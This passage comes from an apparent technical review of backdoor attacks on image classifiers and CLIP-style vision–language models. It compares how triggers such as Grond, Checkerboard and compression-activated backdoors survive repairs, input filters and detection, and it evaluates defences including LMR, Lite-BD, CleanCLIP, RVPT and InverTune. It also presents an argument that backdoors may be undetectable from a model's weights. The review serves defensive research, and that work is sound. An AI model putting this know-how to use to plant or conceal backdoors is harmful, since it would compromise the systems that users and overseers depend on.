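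A test with another network, InceptionNeXt, isolates the effect of spreading the backdoor. FT-SAM reduced the ASR from 96.81% to 2.37% without the limit on sensitive neurons, but left it at 92.02% with the limit. The 2.37% result also suggests that Grond's noise is not enough on its own. The noise comes from a search for a pattern that makes an ordinary model choose the target class, so it might fool a clean model too. If it were enough, though, it should still have worked on the repaired model without the limit.

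On ImageNet the noise may account for much more of the ASR. AdvDoor uses the same trigger as Grond without the limit, and still had an ASR of 98.90% after FT-SAM, compared with 95.05% for Grond. Spreading the backdoor therefore can't have been necessary for it to survive there. Testing the same noise on a clean ImageNet model would show how much of either figure comes from a backdoor.

Xu and colleagues tested FT-SAM, i-BAU and FST against Grond on four other kinds of network, with two versions of the trigger for each. By their own 60% standard, the repair succeeded in seven of these 24 tests. FT-SAM reduced the ASR to 2.17% in one InceptionNeXt model without lowering accuracy, and i-BAU reduced it to 14.53% in a VGG16. In five of the seven, the trigger had been fitted to a different type of network from the victim's, so Grond's resistance to repair depends partly on a good match between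 the two.

Another defence, CT, requires the training data, so a customer who receives only the finished model can't use it. CT trains a model on the suspect images and randomly relabelled clean ones. The random labels disrupt ordinary classification but tend to leave the link between the trigger and its label intact, so CT flags the images for which the model still predicts the given label. At 5% poisoning, CT found 2,499 of Grond's 2,500 poisoned images and wrongly flagged 671 others. At 1%, it found only 208 of 500 and wrongly flagged 6,690.

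### A checkerboard in twenty pictures

Grond requires control of the training run, but *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a clean-label attack by someone who can alter only a few pictures of the target class. The trigger is a fine checkerboard, the same for every image, that makes alternate pixels slightly lighter and darker. On CIFAR-10 it changes each colour value by 10 steps. Poisoning 20 of 50,000 images gave an ASR of 95.72%, while a clean model assigned 5.20% of images with the pattern to the target class.

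Yang and colleagues tested anti-backdoor learning (ABL) and FT-SAM with 5% clean data. Defenders use ABL to train their own models on data they don't trust. ABL assumes that a model learns poisoned images faster than ordinary ones, so it sets aside the images whose loss falls unusually early, trains on the rest, and then uses the set-aside images to unlearn the backdoor.

| Defence | CIFAR-10, clean accuracy | CIFAR-10, ASR | 100-class ImageNet, clean accuracy | 100-class ImageNet, ASR |
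|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.55% | 95.72% | 69.94% | 83.76% |
| FT-SAM | 94.54% | 94.81% | 69.85% | 83.51% |
| ABL | 91.37% | 97.63% | 67.83% | 84.39% |

ABL fails here because it assumes that poisoned images have lower loss than clean ones early in training. The loss on these poisoned images was as high as on clean images or higher, so ABL set aside clean images, which reduced accuracy and left the backdoor in place. A model may learn a trigger early when the labels are false, but the trigger is less useful for fitting images with correct labels, and twenty images have little influence on early training.

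The FT-SAM result is harder to interpret because the repair hardly changed anything. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 0.01 points, compared with an average of 1.8 points in Xu and colleagues' tests. Checkerboard may resist FT-SAM, or the repair may have been too weak to test it. Repeating the repair at increasing strengths, and recording the ASR and accuracy each time, would distinguish the two explanations.

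PoisonSpot, a detector made for clean-label attacks, also did poorly, finding one of the twenty poisoned images and wrongly flagging 73.84% of the clean ones. A defender who knows the pattern can do better by estimating the checkerboard in each incoming image and subtracting it. That lowered the ASR to 50.04% on CIFAR-10 and 53.30% on ImageNet with little or no loss of accuracy, but doubling the trigger's strength raised it again to 89.19% and 84.58%. Strong blurring lowered the ASR to nearly zero on CIFAR-10, but a coarser checkerboard, planted with 100 images instead of 20, still succeeded 51% to 71% of the time.

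The pattern is also very easy to learn, since a single poisoned image was enough for an ASR of 74.41%. A clean model might therefore reach as high an ASR as a repaired one in the retraining test for residual backdoors.

### Do these triggers borrow the target's features?

A backdoor may survive repair because its trigger activates features the model also uses to recognise the target class. If a backdoor that makes the model label images as birds depends on features of real birds, removing those features also makes the model worse at recognising birds, and fine-tuning on clean images tends to preserve them.

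Grond provides some support. With the same training method, random noise achieved an ASR of only 1.28% even before repair. Noise computed separately for each image reached 69.33%, which FT-SAM lowered to 24.56%. Grond's own noise, a single pattern fitted to the target class over many images, fell from 98.04% to 80.07%. The more consistently the noise represented the target class, the better it survived repair.

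In another test, Xu and colleagues used a shrunken photograph of a car as the trigger, with either "automobile" or "airplane" as the target class. If resemblance to the target protected the backdoor, it should have survived repair better with automobiles as the target. In the clean-label version, FT-SAM instead left an ASR of 9.38% for automobiles and 31.37% for airplanes. Xu and colleagues respond that one small picture represents the features of a class poorly. That may be true, but then the resemblance explanation applies only to triggers that an optimiser has fitted to the model.

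Resemblance between the trigger and the target class doesn't explain Checkerboard well. The attack computes its pattern without any images of the target class, and clean models seldom respond to the pattern. The attack also worked with each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as the target, with an average ASR of 93.04%, and one pattern can hardly resemble birds, trucks and frogs equally. Yang and colleagues suggest instead that the model's response is spread over features that FT-SAM doesn't suppress much.

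According to Wang and colleagues, DSA survives because its trigger moves images into regions of the model's feature space that contain few clean images, so fine-tuning on clean images corrects little there. They report ASRs 50 to 85 points above those of the strongest rival attacks after fine-tuning defences. This mechanism is nearly the opposite of Grond's, in which triggered images mix with clean images of the target class.

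Both accounts can be true if a backdoor's survival depends on how much clean images correct the model. Clean images provide no correction in a region that contains none of them, and where triggered images overlap with the target class, they reinforce the model's existing answer. Exact repair, which trains the model on triggered images with their true labels, would test this explanation for Grond. If it removed the backdoor without changing the target class's accuracy, the model would not have needed the features that triggered images share with that class.

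### The argument that nobody can detect the backdoor

Eggen and colleagues argue that a defender may be unable to tell from a model's weights whether it has a backdoor. They build on a cryptographic proof by Goldwasser and colleagues about a network with one layer of random weights. An attacker makes these weights vary slightly more along a secret random direction. If a related mathematical problem is as hard as researchers believe, no efficient program can reliably distinguish the altered weights from ordinary random ones.

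Modern networks have trained weights, which aren't independent random numbers. But a trained model already contains directions that separate its classes, such as ships from trucks. Eggen and colleagues strengthen one of these near the model's output, then compute a trigger that pushes images along it. A defender who has one set of weights W must choose between two hypotheses:

H₀: W comes from μ(0, S)

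H₁: W comes from μ(0, S′ + θννᵀ)

Here μ is the unknown distribution of trained weights, with mean zero, and S describes how the weights vary together in a clean model. Under H₁, ν is the strengthened direction, θ is how much the attacker strengthened it, and S′ describes the remaining variation. Ordinary training also produces directions with unusually high variation, so a defender who finds one can't easily tell whether an attacker caused it.

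Eggen and colleagues present this as a conjecture and list its limits. The original proof needs a random direction, but their direction follows from the classes, and they assume a strong defender could estimate it. They also assume the defender can't train clean models to learn what ordinary weights look like. The change has to be small, but they don't know how small. The argument covers only the weights, so a defender might still notice the trigger in an image.

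Even a proof wouldn't show that the backdoor is hard to remove, because a defender can repair every model she receives without first deciding which ones are suspicious. That depends on experiments. Eggen and colleagues tested a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer on CIFAR-10 and three collections of medical images. Their ASR counts images from only one source class, such as ships that the model should call trucks. These are the results over 16 pairs of classes:

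| Model | Mean ASR | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Clean, with the same trigger | 53% | 0%, 96% |
| Backdoored, no repair | 93% | 85%, 100% |
| Backdoored, after pruning | 88% | 44%, 100% |
| Backdoored, after clipping large weights | 82% | 35%, 100% |
| Backdoored, after adding noise to the weights | 83% | 55%, 100% |

They limited the accuracy loss from each of these three repairs to about 5%. They also report that the ASR stayed high under fine-tuning and fine-pruning, which they ran for only five epochs.

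These numbers need to be compared with those for clean models, where the trigger already works on more than half of the images on average. It might work on more if the attacker had computed it for the clean model. For one pair of blood-cell types, the clean ResNet-18 had an ASR of 49% and the backdoored one 90%. Clipping lowered the backdoored model's ASR to 54%, within the margin of error of the clean model's, while its accuracy fell from 97% to 96%. So the claim that no defence neutralises the backdoor without ruining the model is wrong for this case, unless clipping would also have lowered the clean model's ASR substantially.

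Planting the backdoor sometimes lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy, from 94% to 89% for one CIFAR-10 pair and from 93% to 84% for one pair of tissue types. Neural Cleanse missed all 16 backdoors, but it searches for a pattern that moves images of every class to the target, and these triggers only need to work on images from one class.

### Backdoors that appear after compression

A tester can also measure a low ASR because the backdoor isn't active yet. Companies often compress a model before putting it on a phone or camera. They may prune it or quantise it, which means rounding its weights to fewer possible values. An attacker can prepare a model so that this step activates the backdoor:

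Before compression: f(x) = f(τ(x)) = y

After compression: f_Q(x) = y, but f_Q(τ(x)) = t

τ adds the trigger, y is the true label and t the target class. The tester's ASR for the original model f is near zero even with the right trigger, and a repair that looks for abnormal behaviour has little to find. The ASR has to come from the compressed model f_Q, because that is the one people will use.

Yang, Xu and colleagues, in *Logit-Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, propose a repair for both this kind of backdoor and the ordinary kind. The defence, LMR, first makes a copy of the model unlearn some clean images. The class that the damaged copy then favours most is the suspected target. LMR returns to the original model and trains it to keep that class's score well below the highest other score on clean images of the other classes:

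penalty = max(0, z_c − max z_j + 3)

z_c is the suspected class's score, and max z_j is the highest score among the other classes. If a cat picture scores 8 for "cat" and 6 for the suspected class, the penalty is 6 − 8 + 3 = 1. It disappears once the gap reaches 3. A trigger, or the rounding of weights, then has to shift the scores further to change the answer. LMR also deletes the inputs to the last layer whose weights for the suspected class changed most during this training, and ends with a short round of fine-tuning.

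On CIFAR-10 with 1% clean data, LMR left ASRs between 0.17% and 0.93% for seven ordinary backdoors, with clean accuracy between 94.5% and 95.9%. The seven included DFST, a feature-based attack that still had a 100% ASR after fine-pruning. In its developers' tests, LMR also worked against three compression-activated backdoors, measured after the weights were reduced to 8 bits or half of them were deleted.

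These ASRs are about as low as ordinary errors would produce, but LMR may achieve them by lowering the target's score while leaving some of the response to the trigger in place. A stronger trigger could then still raise the target's score enough to close the wider gap. The method's 12 test attacks also don't include Grond or Checkerboard, so its success is only weak evidence that it would work against either.

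### The same repair in two laboratories

Inventors of attacks, like inventors of repairs, choose their own test conditions. The two papers with the widest comparisons here overlap on five attacks and three repairs, all on a ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the ASR after repair from Xu and colleagues first, then the one from the LMR paper:

| Backdoor | Fine-pruning | i-BAU | RNP |
|---|---|---|---|
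| BadNets | 71.71%, 4.04% | 76.02%, 4.37% | 13.82%, 0.76% |
| Blended | 99.99%, 9.39% | 8.84%, 17.23% | 57.98%, 1.16% |
| Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack | 93.57%, 8.17% | 5.11%, 31.23% | 33.60%, 3.47% |
| WaNet | 4.60%, 1.42% | 0.81%, 0.96% | 3.17%, 0.61% |
| DFST | 93.84%, 100.00% | 19.11%, 24.16% | 12.68%, 99.86% |

In six of the 15 cases, the two figures differ by more than 50 points. Self-interest doesn't explain most of these gaps. In five of the six, Xu and colleagues report the higher ASR, though they would benefit if rival attacks looked weak, and the LMR paper reports the lower one, though it would benefit if rival repairs looked weak. The papers use different poisoning rates (5% and 10%), and details of their triggers and repairs also differ, though both use a 3×3 patch for BadNets.

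Grond's 80.07% success rate after FT-SAM likewise comes from a single set-up, with one laboratory, 500 clean images and standard settings, and a different set-up could raise or lower it substantially. It is still better evidence that a backdoor can survive repair than Checkerboard's 94.81%, because FT-SAM measurably changed the Grond model and removed the other attacks under the same conditions.

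## Cleaning the image instead of the model: blurring, rescaling and compression

Grond's backdoor survived nine repairs. Many customers can't attempt any repair, because they use a classifier over the internet, sending images and receiving labels without access to the weights. They can still alter each image before sending it, in the hope of damaging a trigger. *REFINE* (2025) recommends this approach for models that users don't own and can't change.

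If T adds the trigger and g is the filter, the ASR becomes

ASR with filter = Pr[ f(g(T(x))) = t | y ≠ t ]

The model f has the same weights as before, so this ASR measures the filter and the model together. The survey *Backdoor Learning* (2020) distinguishes preprocessing, which changes the trigger in the image, from model reconstruction, which tries to remove the backdoor from the model. A filter can work because an attack may fail when the trigger at test time differs from the one in the training images (*BackdoorBox*, 2023).

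### What a filter does to a patch, a fine pattern and a warp

Blurring replaces each pixel with an average of its neighbourhood. A 3×3 averaging blur dims a white 2×2 patch (value 255) on a black background (value 0) to at most 4/9 × 255 ≈ 113. In a 6×6 patch, the inner 16 pixels stay at 255 because all their neighbours are white.

Patch size may explain why two papers report very different results for ZIP. This filter blurs the image, then restores the detail with a diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise into realistic pictures. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) used a 2×2 patch on CIFAR-10, and ZIP lowered the ASR from 100% to 0.90%. *Lite-BD* (Miah and Bi, 2026) used a 6×6 patch, and the ASR stayed at 100% after ZIP.

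Shrinking an image also averages pixels. In the Checkerboard trigger, every 2×2 block contains two lighter and two darker pixels, so its average change is zero. If the checkerboard's squares were two pixels wide and lined up with the blocks, halving the image's width and height would preserve the full change.

JPEG compression describes each 8×8 block of pixels as a sum of wave patterns, from a flat tone to fine detail. It rounds the amount c of each pattern to a multiple of a step q:

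c′ = q × round(c / q)

With q = 20, an amount of 65 becomes 60 and 8 becomes 0. The steps are usually larger for fine patterns, which people hardly notice, so a faint, fine trigger tends to disappear. Yang and colleagues found that JPEG at quality settings from 50 to 85 kept the ASR of Checkerboard below 1% on CIFAR-10, even when they strengthened the trigger at test time. A coarser version of the trigger still worked under milder compression. They conclude that the filter depends on the pattern's frequency and doesn't remove the underlying vulnerability.

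Shrinking and then enlarging images lowered the ASR of WaNet from 100% to 6.6% in Miah and Bi's tests, although WaNet's trigger is a warp, with no separate pattern to average away. If the warp moves an edge by one pixel, halving the image reduces the shift to half a pixel, and enlarging the image restores it. The model may therefore rely more on fine traces of the warping, such as softened edges, than on the displacement. Nguyen and Tran had seen early WaNet models learn artefacts of this kind.

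### The two stages of Lite-BD

Lite-BD needs only the labels the model returns. Miah and Bi chose its first stage after testing ten kinds of alteration on 100 images and finding that shrinking and then enlarging them lowered the ASR most. This stage shrinks the image by a random factor, then enlarges it with a super-resolution network, which has learned from other photographs to add plausible detail. If the model labels the resized image differently from the original, the defender treats the original as triggered and keeps the new label.

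If the label stays the same, stage 2 divides the result of stage 1, x′, into frequency bands and makes one copy without each band:

x̃ᵢ = F⁻¹(Mᵢ · F(x′))

F is the Fourier transform, which expresses an image as a sum of waves, and Mᵢ is 0 inside band i and 1 elsewhere. The model labels every copy. If removing a band changes the label, the defender uses that copy. If removing any of several bands changes it, she prefers the copy without the band that holds the finest detail. If no copy changes the label, she keeps the original image.

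Miah and Bi ran each stage alone on 1,000 images per attack. Stage 1 lowered the ASR of the BadNets patch to 4.0%, while stage 2 left it at 98.2%. Stage 2 worked better against the smooth LF pattern (94.4% after stage 1, 21.1% after stage 2) and against SIG, a clean-label attack that adds regular stripes (95.3% and 3.2%). Broad stripes survive shrinking because enough pixels remain to represent them. For example, a wave with six cycles across 32 pixels still has more than the required two pixels per cycle after the image is halved.

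These are the CIFAR-10 results for the full method with two super-resolution networks, Real-ESRGAN (RE) and SwinIR (SW). Without the filter, every attack had an ASR of at least 99.7%.

| Attack | Clean accuracy, before and after (RE) | ASR (RE) | Recovered accuracy (RE) | ASR (SW) | Recovered accuracy (SW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 95.0%, 86.5% | 2.4% | 91.1% | 2.4% | 89.7% |
| Blended | 94.6%, 88.5% | 2.3% | 83.8% | 16.4% | 65.9% |
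| WaNet | 94.5%, 88.6% | 5.2% | 87.7% | 4.1% | 85.7% |
| SIG | 86.6%, 88.8% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 1.1% | 51.6% |
| Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack | 86.5%, 88.9% | 0.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% | 86.6% |
| BppAttack (fewer colour levels) | 94.5%, 88.1% | 1.3% | 90.3% | 5.8% | 76.7% |
| Trojan | 94.7%, 88.1% | 7.2% | 80.6% | 8.4% | 71.0% |
| LF | 94.4%, 88.4% | 1.6% | 89.3% | 1.6% | 89.3% |
| Poison-Ink (a faint trigger) | 94.6%, 87.3% | 14.8% | 77.9% | 20.9% | 63.1% |
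| LIRA | 94.1%, 88.7% | 1.4% | 89.0% | 22.4% | 56.7% |
| Mean | 93.3%, 88.2% | 7.2% | 82.1% | 8.3% | 73.6% |

The BadNets model classifies more triggered images correctly (91.1%) than clean ones (86.5%), probably because of the rule about changed labels. Most triggered images change label in stage 1 and stop there. Clean images usually keep their label, so they go on to stage 2, where removing any one of the bands may replace a correct label with a wrong one.

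For the two clean-label attacks, clean accuracy rises by more than two points when the filter is applied. A filter that discards detail is unlikely to cause such a rise, so the accuracies with and without the filter may not have been measured on the same images.

Lite-BD did worse on other data. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, the RE version lowered mean clean accuracy from 93.7% to 73.4% and left a mean ASR of 11.3%. On the GTSRB traffic signs, the patch still had an ASR of 54.4%. The mean ASR there was 20.0%, but this includes an ASR of 51.5% for LIRA. That figure and LIRA's recovered accuracy of 80.4% cannot both be right, because only images of the target class can count towards both.

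### When the attack fails and the answer is still wrong

SwinIR reduced the ASR of SIG from 99.9% to 1.1%, one of the best results in the table by ASR alone, but recovered accuracy was only 51.6%. Out of every 100 striped images, the model gave about 52 their true label, 47 some other wrong label and one the attacker's label.

Lite-BD's design makes such results likely. The defender knows neither the true label nor the target, so she can only check whether the label changes. A change from the target to any other class lowers the ASR, even if that class is wrong. On MobileNetV1, a smaller network, Lite-BD lowered the ASR of SIG to 0.4%, with a recovered accuracy of 26.2%.

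In Miah and Bi's tests on traffic signs, ShrinkPad, an older filter that shrinks the image and pads the border, reduced the ASR of Blended to 0.7%. The attack failed because the model could no longer classify most images, getting only 5.5% right with or without the trigger.

SemPurify shows the same conflict in a milder form. Like ZIP, it blurs the image and restores it with a diffusion model, but it guides the restoration with tags, such as "church" and "tower", and numerical features that describe the original image. Against a patch trigger on ten ImageNet classes, the tags alone gave an ASR of 0.16% and a recovered accuracy of 69.22%. Adding the features raised the ASR to 0.99% and recovered accuracy to 83.18%. The second version is clearly the better filter, although its ASR is six times as high.

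### Triggers that survive compression

Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, studied what happens when the poisoned images pass through ordinary compression on their way to the victim. They compressed the training images as well as the test images, so their results don't measure a filter in front of a finished model. They compared JPEG 2000 and BPG, two conventional formats, with codecs that use neural networks. The first three triggers were FTrojan, which adds faint changes to chosen frequencies, BppAttack and WaNet. The last column shows a trigger that Li and colleagues adapted to compression. These are the ASRs on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, except where the table names another network:

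| Compression | FTrojan | BppAttack | WaNet | WaNet, MobileNetV2 | Adapted trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG 2000 | 12.35% | 48.27% | 75.09% | 15.23% | 99.56% |
| BPG | 13.07% | 44.97% | 76.97% | 15.97% | 100.00% |
| Cheng-2020 (learned) | 11.89% | 43.73% | 77.32% | 16.64% | 100.00% |
| ELIC (learned) | 12.64% | 46.73% | 78.32% | 14.12% | 99.77% |

FTrojan fails under all four. If the count included images of the target class, those alone would give an ASR of about 10%, so FTrojan's true ASR may be close to zero, but Li and colleagues report no clean baseline to check this against. BppAttack loses about half its effect. WaNet still mostly works in the ResNet-18 but nearly fails in MobileNetV2, so the outcome depends on the model as well as the compression.

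The adapted trigger succeeds almost every time, and clean accuracy stays close to that of a clean model. A second compression weakened the trigger only with a large loss of clean accuracy. On the traffic signs, JPEG at quality 50 lowered the ASR of one version from 100% to 73.27% and clean accuracy from 99.13% to 90.02%. At quality 90, the ASR was still 96.57%.

A trigger adapted to one codec doesn't always work under another. Li and colleagues also adapted an existing clean-label trigger to Cheng-2020, which raised its ASR under that codec from 23.54% to 67.53%. Under ELIC, the adapted trigger's ASR was only 11.07%. A defender might therefore benefit from a filter the attacker didn't expect, but one trigger and one pair of codecs aren't enough to tell how often this would work.

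Attackers had anticipated compression before. *Compression-Resistant Backdoor Attack against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a backdoor on CIFAR-10 whose ASR hardly changes under JPEG compression at quality settings above 30. The attacker must control the training run. *Color Backdoor* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a trigger that an attacker can use with only the ability to poison the data. It shifts the colour of every pixel by the same amount, and the picture still looks natural.

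Blurring preserves such a shift because its weights sum to 1. If t is the shift,

blur(x + t) = blur(x) + t

JPEG also keeps the average colour of each block with little error. Jiang and colleagues define the shift in a colour space other than the usual red, green and blue, so the equation is only approximate for ordinary pixel values. Their tests on CIFAR-10 applied the filters to test images only, with these ASRs:

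| Trigger | No filter | ShrinkPad | JPEG, quality 75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 99.98% | 75.20% | 41.56% |
| Blended | 96.03% | 17.25% | 16.72% |
| WaNet | 96.14% | 57.13% | 13.05% |
| Photo filter | 99.14% | 92.57% | 23.16% |
| Colour shift | 97.55% | 93.61% | 96.89% |

WaNet's 13.05% after JPEG compression is far below the 50.76% that Li and colleagues measured with JPEG on the same type of network. The difference fits the explanation in *BackdoorBox*, because Li and colleagues' model was trained on compressed warps and could recognise them, while Jiang and colleagues' model was given them only at test time. The two experiments also used different image sizes, so the comparison is only suggestive.

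A defender who suspects a colour trigger can shift the colours of each incoming image at random. Jiang and colleagues tried this 50 times. The ASR clearly fell only when the random shift happened to oppose the trigger. In some runs, the ASR rose while clean accuracy dropped.

### What filtering costs

Every image goes through the filter, so clean images lose detail too. JPEG at quality 75 lowered clean accuracy by 6 to 13 points across the nine backdoored models of Jiang and colleagues. These are mean results on CIFAR-10 from the two papers that compare filters, over ten attacks for Miah and Bi and five for Yu and colleagues. Each cell gives clean accuracy, ASR and recovered accuracy:

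| Filter | Miah and Bi | Yu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| ShrinkPad | 69.6%, 39.0%, 36.0% | 65.3%, 21.9%, 43.5% |
| ZIP | 87.9%, 40.4%, 51.2% | 75.7%, 2.7%, 71.7% |
| SampDetox (adds noise, then restores) | 77.9%, 29.4%, 49.8% | 78.1%, 0.9%, 74.5% |
| Lite-BD (RE) | 88.2%, 7.2%, 82.1% | Not tested |
| SemPurify | Not tested | 86.3%, 1.2%, 85.0% |

In each paper's tests, its own filter has the highest recovered accuracy, and this report includes no outside test of either filter. Yu and colleagues apparently count images of the target class in recovered accuracy, since their unfiltered models score about 10% even at an ASR of 100%. Counting these images slightly inflates their figures.

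The restoring network also needs suitable training data. On the traffic signs, mean clean accuracy with SampDetox was 87.5% in Miah and Bi's tests and 51.9% in Yu and colleagues'. Miah and Bi say that the diffusion models in their comparison had been trained on the test datasets, whereas Yu and colleagues allowed no clean data from the task. A customer who has only a model and an incoming image has no such data either.

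Unlike a one-time repair, a filter takes computing time for every image. On CIFAR-10, Lite-BD averaged 0.05 seconds per image, ZIP 1.70 and SampDetox 6.17. Lite-BD took 0.02 seconds for the patch, which stage 1 usually stops, and 0.12 seconds for LF, which usually needs stage 2. Clean images normally go through both stages, so the time in everyday use is probably closer to 0.12 seconds. Each extra copy is also another query, which matters if the service charges by the image. On larger, 256×256-pixel images, Yu and colleagues measured 0.51 seconds for SemPurify, 1.04 for ZIP and 12.21 for SampDetox, using a data-centre graphics card.

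The protection lasts only while the filter is in place. If a company filters images on its website but uses the same model in a phone app without the filter, the backdoor still works at full strength in the app.

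## Image triggers in vision–language models

Vision–language models connect images with free text. Some score how well a caption fits an image, while others write captions or answer questions about it. A pixel trigger can make either kind connect an image with text the attacker chose, whereas a classifier's backdoor can only lead to one of its existing labels. Many products build on the same few published models, so a backdoor in one set of weights can spread widely.

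### How CLIP matches images to captions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has two networks, one for images and one for text. Each converts its input into a list of numbers, the embedding. OpenAI trained the networks together on 400 million captioned images, so that a picture's embedding points in nearly the same direction as its own caption's and away from those of other captions. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures the fit:

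fit(x, t) = cos(E_I(x), E_T(t))

Here x is the image, t the text, and E_I and E_T are the image and text networks.

CLIP has no built-in classes, so to use it as a classifier, someone writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a banana", and picks the class whose caption best matches the image. The ASR then means the same as for any other classifier.

An attacker plants the backdoor by adding a trigger to some training pictures and giving them captions about the target. In *InverTune* (2026), Sun, Li and colleagues tested BadCLIP, an attack that optimises a patch specifically for CLIP, with "mushroom" as the target. Triggered pictures from nine other classes matched the mushroom caption, with a cosine similarity of 0.23 to 0.24, more closely than their own captions, at 0.08 to 0.14.

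### CleanCLIP and altered triggers

The simplest repair continues CLIP's training on clean pictures and captions. CleanCLIP adds a task that treats images and text separately:

L = L(image, caption) + L(image, altered image) + L(caption, altered caption)

The image network is trained to match each picture with an altered copy of itself, and the text network is trained to do the same with captions. Matching a picture with its copy requires no caption, so this part of the training rewards the image network for representing what the picture shows, regardless of its caption. This is meant to weaken the link between the trigger and the target's captions.

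Zhu, Liang and Wu tested both repairs in the CLIP part of their study of altered triggers. They trained OpenAI's model further on 500,000 captioned web pictures, of which 1,500 (0.3%) carried a trigger, with "banana" as the target. They then measured the ASR on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The last column shows the result of searching for a small change to the trigger, with access to the repaired model and the same limit of 0.05 per colour value as in their main tests on classifiers:

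| Trigger | No repair | Fine-tuning | CleanCLIP | CleanCLIP, altered trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 96.65% | 64.60% | 17.29% | 57.76% |
| Blended | 97.71% | 49.77% | 18.57% | 89.61% |
| SIG (stripes) | 77.71% | 30.91% | 21.68% | 87.04% |
| TrojanVQA | 98.21% | 82.07% | 49.82% | 87.43% |
| Mean | 92.57% | 56.84% | 26.84% | 80.46% |

Even with the original triggers, much of the backdoor still works after CleanCLIP. The model assigns 17.29% of pictures with the BadNets trigger to "banana", while a clean model with 1,000 classes should make that mistake on only about 0.1%.

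The altered triggers are harder to interpret because Zhu, Liang and Wu didn't run the search on a clean CLIP model, and the same search had often succeeded on clean classifiers. In the SIG row, the altered trigger succeeded more often after CleanCLIP than the original had before any repair, which suggests that the change to the trigger does more than restore the old backdoor. The change may have strengthened the trigger or acted as an adversarial perturbation that would also work on a clean model.

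It is hard to guess how a clean CLIP model would have done. Having many classes should make the search harder, as it did on Tiny ImageNet. But Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) found in *Defending Multimodal Backdoored Models by Repulsive Visual Prompt Tuning* that small disturbances shift CLIP's image features much more than those of a similar network trained only on ImageNet.

Both later papers also tested CleanCLIP, again on OpenAI's model with 0.3% of 500,000 training pairs poisoned. These are the ASRs it left on ImageNet:

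| Trigger | Zhu, Liang and Wu | Zhang, He and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 17.29% | 23.79% | 4.62% |
| Blended | 18.57% | 0.25% | 52.36% |
| SIG | 21.68% | Not tested | 36.72% |
| WaNet | Not tested | 11.10% | 24.98% |
| TrojanVQA | 49.82% | 85.64% | Not tested |
| BadCLIP | Not tested | 89.70% | 75.17% |

Against the Blended attack, CleanCLIP appears to succeed completely in one paper and fail in another. Sun and colleagues used random noise as the overlay, a different target class and a ResNet-50 as the image network, whereas Zhang, He and colleagues used a vision transformer. Any of these differences could have affected the results. Both papers report that CleanCLIP fails against BadCLIP, so that attack is the most important test for later repairs.

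### RVPT: adding prompts to a frozen model

Zhang, He and colleagues' repair, RVPT, leaves all of CLIP's weights as they are. It adds sets of adjustable numbers, called prompts, to most layers of the image network, which processes them together with the picture's features. The defender trains only these prompts, using 16 labelled pictures per class:

minimise [ classification error + α × average cosine between new and old features ]

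The first term keeps the features that help tell the classes apart, while the second pushes the features away from those of the backdoored model. Features that respond to the trigger don't help classify clean images, so the training should discard them. Lukas and Kerschbaum's repair for classifiers relies on much the same idea but changes the model's weights.

Against BadCLIP, RVPT lowered the ASR from 99.83% to 2.76%, while clean accuracy rose from 61.33% to 61.81%. The paper's abstract gives the starting ASR as 89.70%, but that is the ASR after CleanCLIP, not before repair. RVPT lowered the ASR to at most 0.11% for the other five triggers. When the prompts were trained without the second term, which pushes the features away, BadCLIP's ASR was still 96.66%, so that term is essential.

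The comparison with CleanCLIP favours RVPT in one respect, because RVPT was trained on 16,000 labelled ImageNet pictures before being tested on ImageNet, whereas CleanCLIP used only general captioned pictures. RVPT also trains the model to ignore whatever doesn't help with the chosen classes, which could make it less useful for recognising anything else.

Zhang, He and colleagues also report recovered accuracy and compare it with a clean model's accuracy on the same triggered pictures:

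| Trigger | Clean model | No repair | CleanCLIP | Linear probe | RVPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 58.29% | 10.36% | 39.66% | 28.02% | 58.94% |
| Blended | 54.16% | 1.05% | 46.12% | 14.94% | 53.27% |
| BadCLIP | 55.34% | 0.18% | 4.25% | 5.64% | 53.90% |

A linear probe drops the text network and trains a new last layer on the unchanged image features. Against Blended, it leaves a low ASR of 5.52%, but it classifies only 14.94% of triggered pictures correctly, compared with 59.69% of clean ones. The overlay can't be hiding enough of the picture to explain this gap, because a clean model classifies 54.16% of the same triggered pictures correctly. The trigger must still distort the features, but the ASR hardly shows this residual backdoor because the distorted features now rarely lead to "banana".

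RVPT's recovered accuracy is close to the clean model's for all three triggers, which is better evidence that the defense works than its low ASR. However, RVPT never changes the weights, so removing its prompts restores the backdoored model. The measurements also use only the original triggers, so they don't show whether an altered trigger would work with the prompts in place.

### InverTune: finding the target before the trigger

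Neural Cleanse searches for a trigger for every class in turn, which is impossible if the target could be any text. InverTune, the repair by Sun and colleagues, therefore looks for the target first. The defender computes one small change that, added to every picture, causes as many errors as possible, whatever the wrong answers are. She then checks which label became more common:

target = the label y with the largest increase P_changed(y) − P_clean(y)

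A backdoored model's errors tend to be the attacker's target label because the backdoor has made that label easy to reach. With BadCLIP, the share of pictures labelled "mushroom" rose by 97.23 percentage points. The next largest rise was 2.13 points, for "agaric", a kind of mushroom. The method also identified the right target for the other five attacks, but sometimes by a small margin. With WaNet, "mushroom" rose by 26.38 points and "agaric" by 25.99.

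The defender next reconstructs a trigger for this target, using a mask and a pattern as in Neural Cleanse. The search rewards a good fit with the target's caption and penalises large masks, visible changes to the picture and large shifts in its embedding. On the backdoored models, the reconstructed triggers had ASRs between 76% and 91%. Finally, the defender finds the neurons that react most to the reconstructed trigger and fine-tunes only those:

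minimise [ change in their activation caused by the trigger + β × change in the model's fit scores on clean pairs ]

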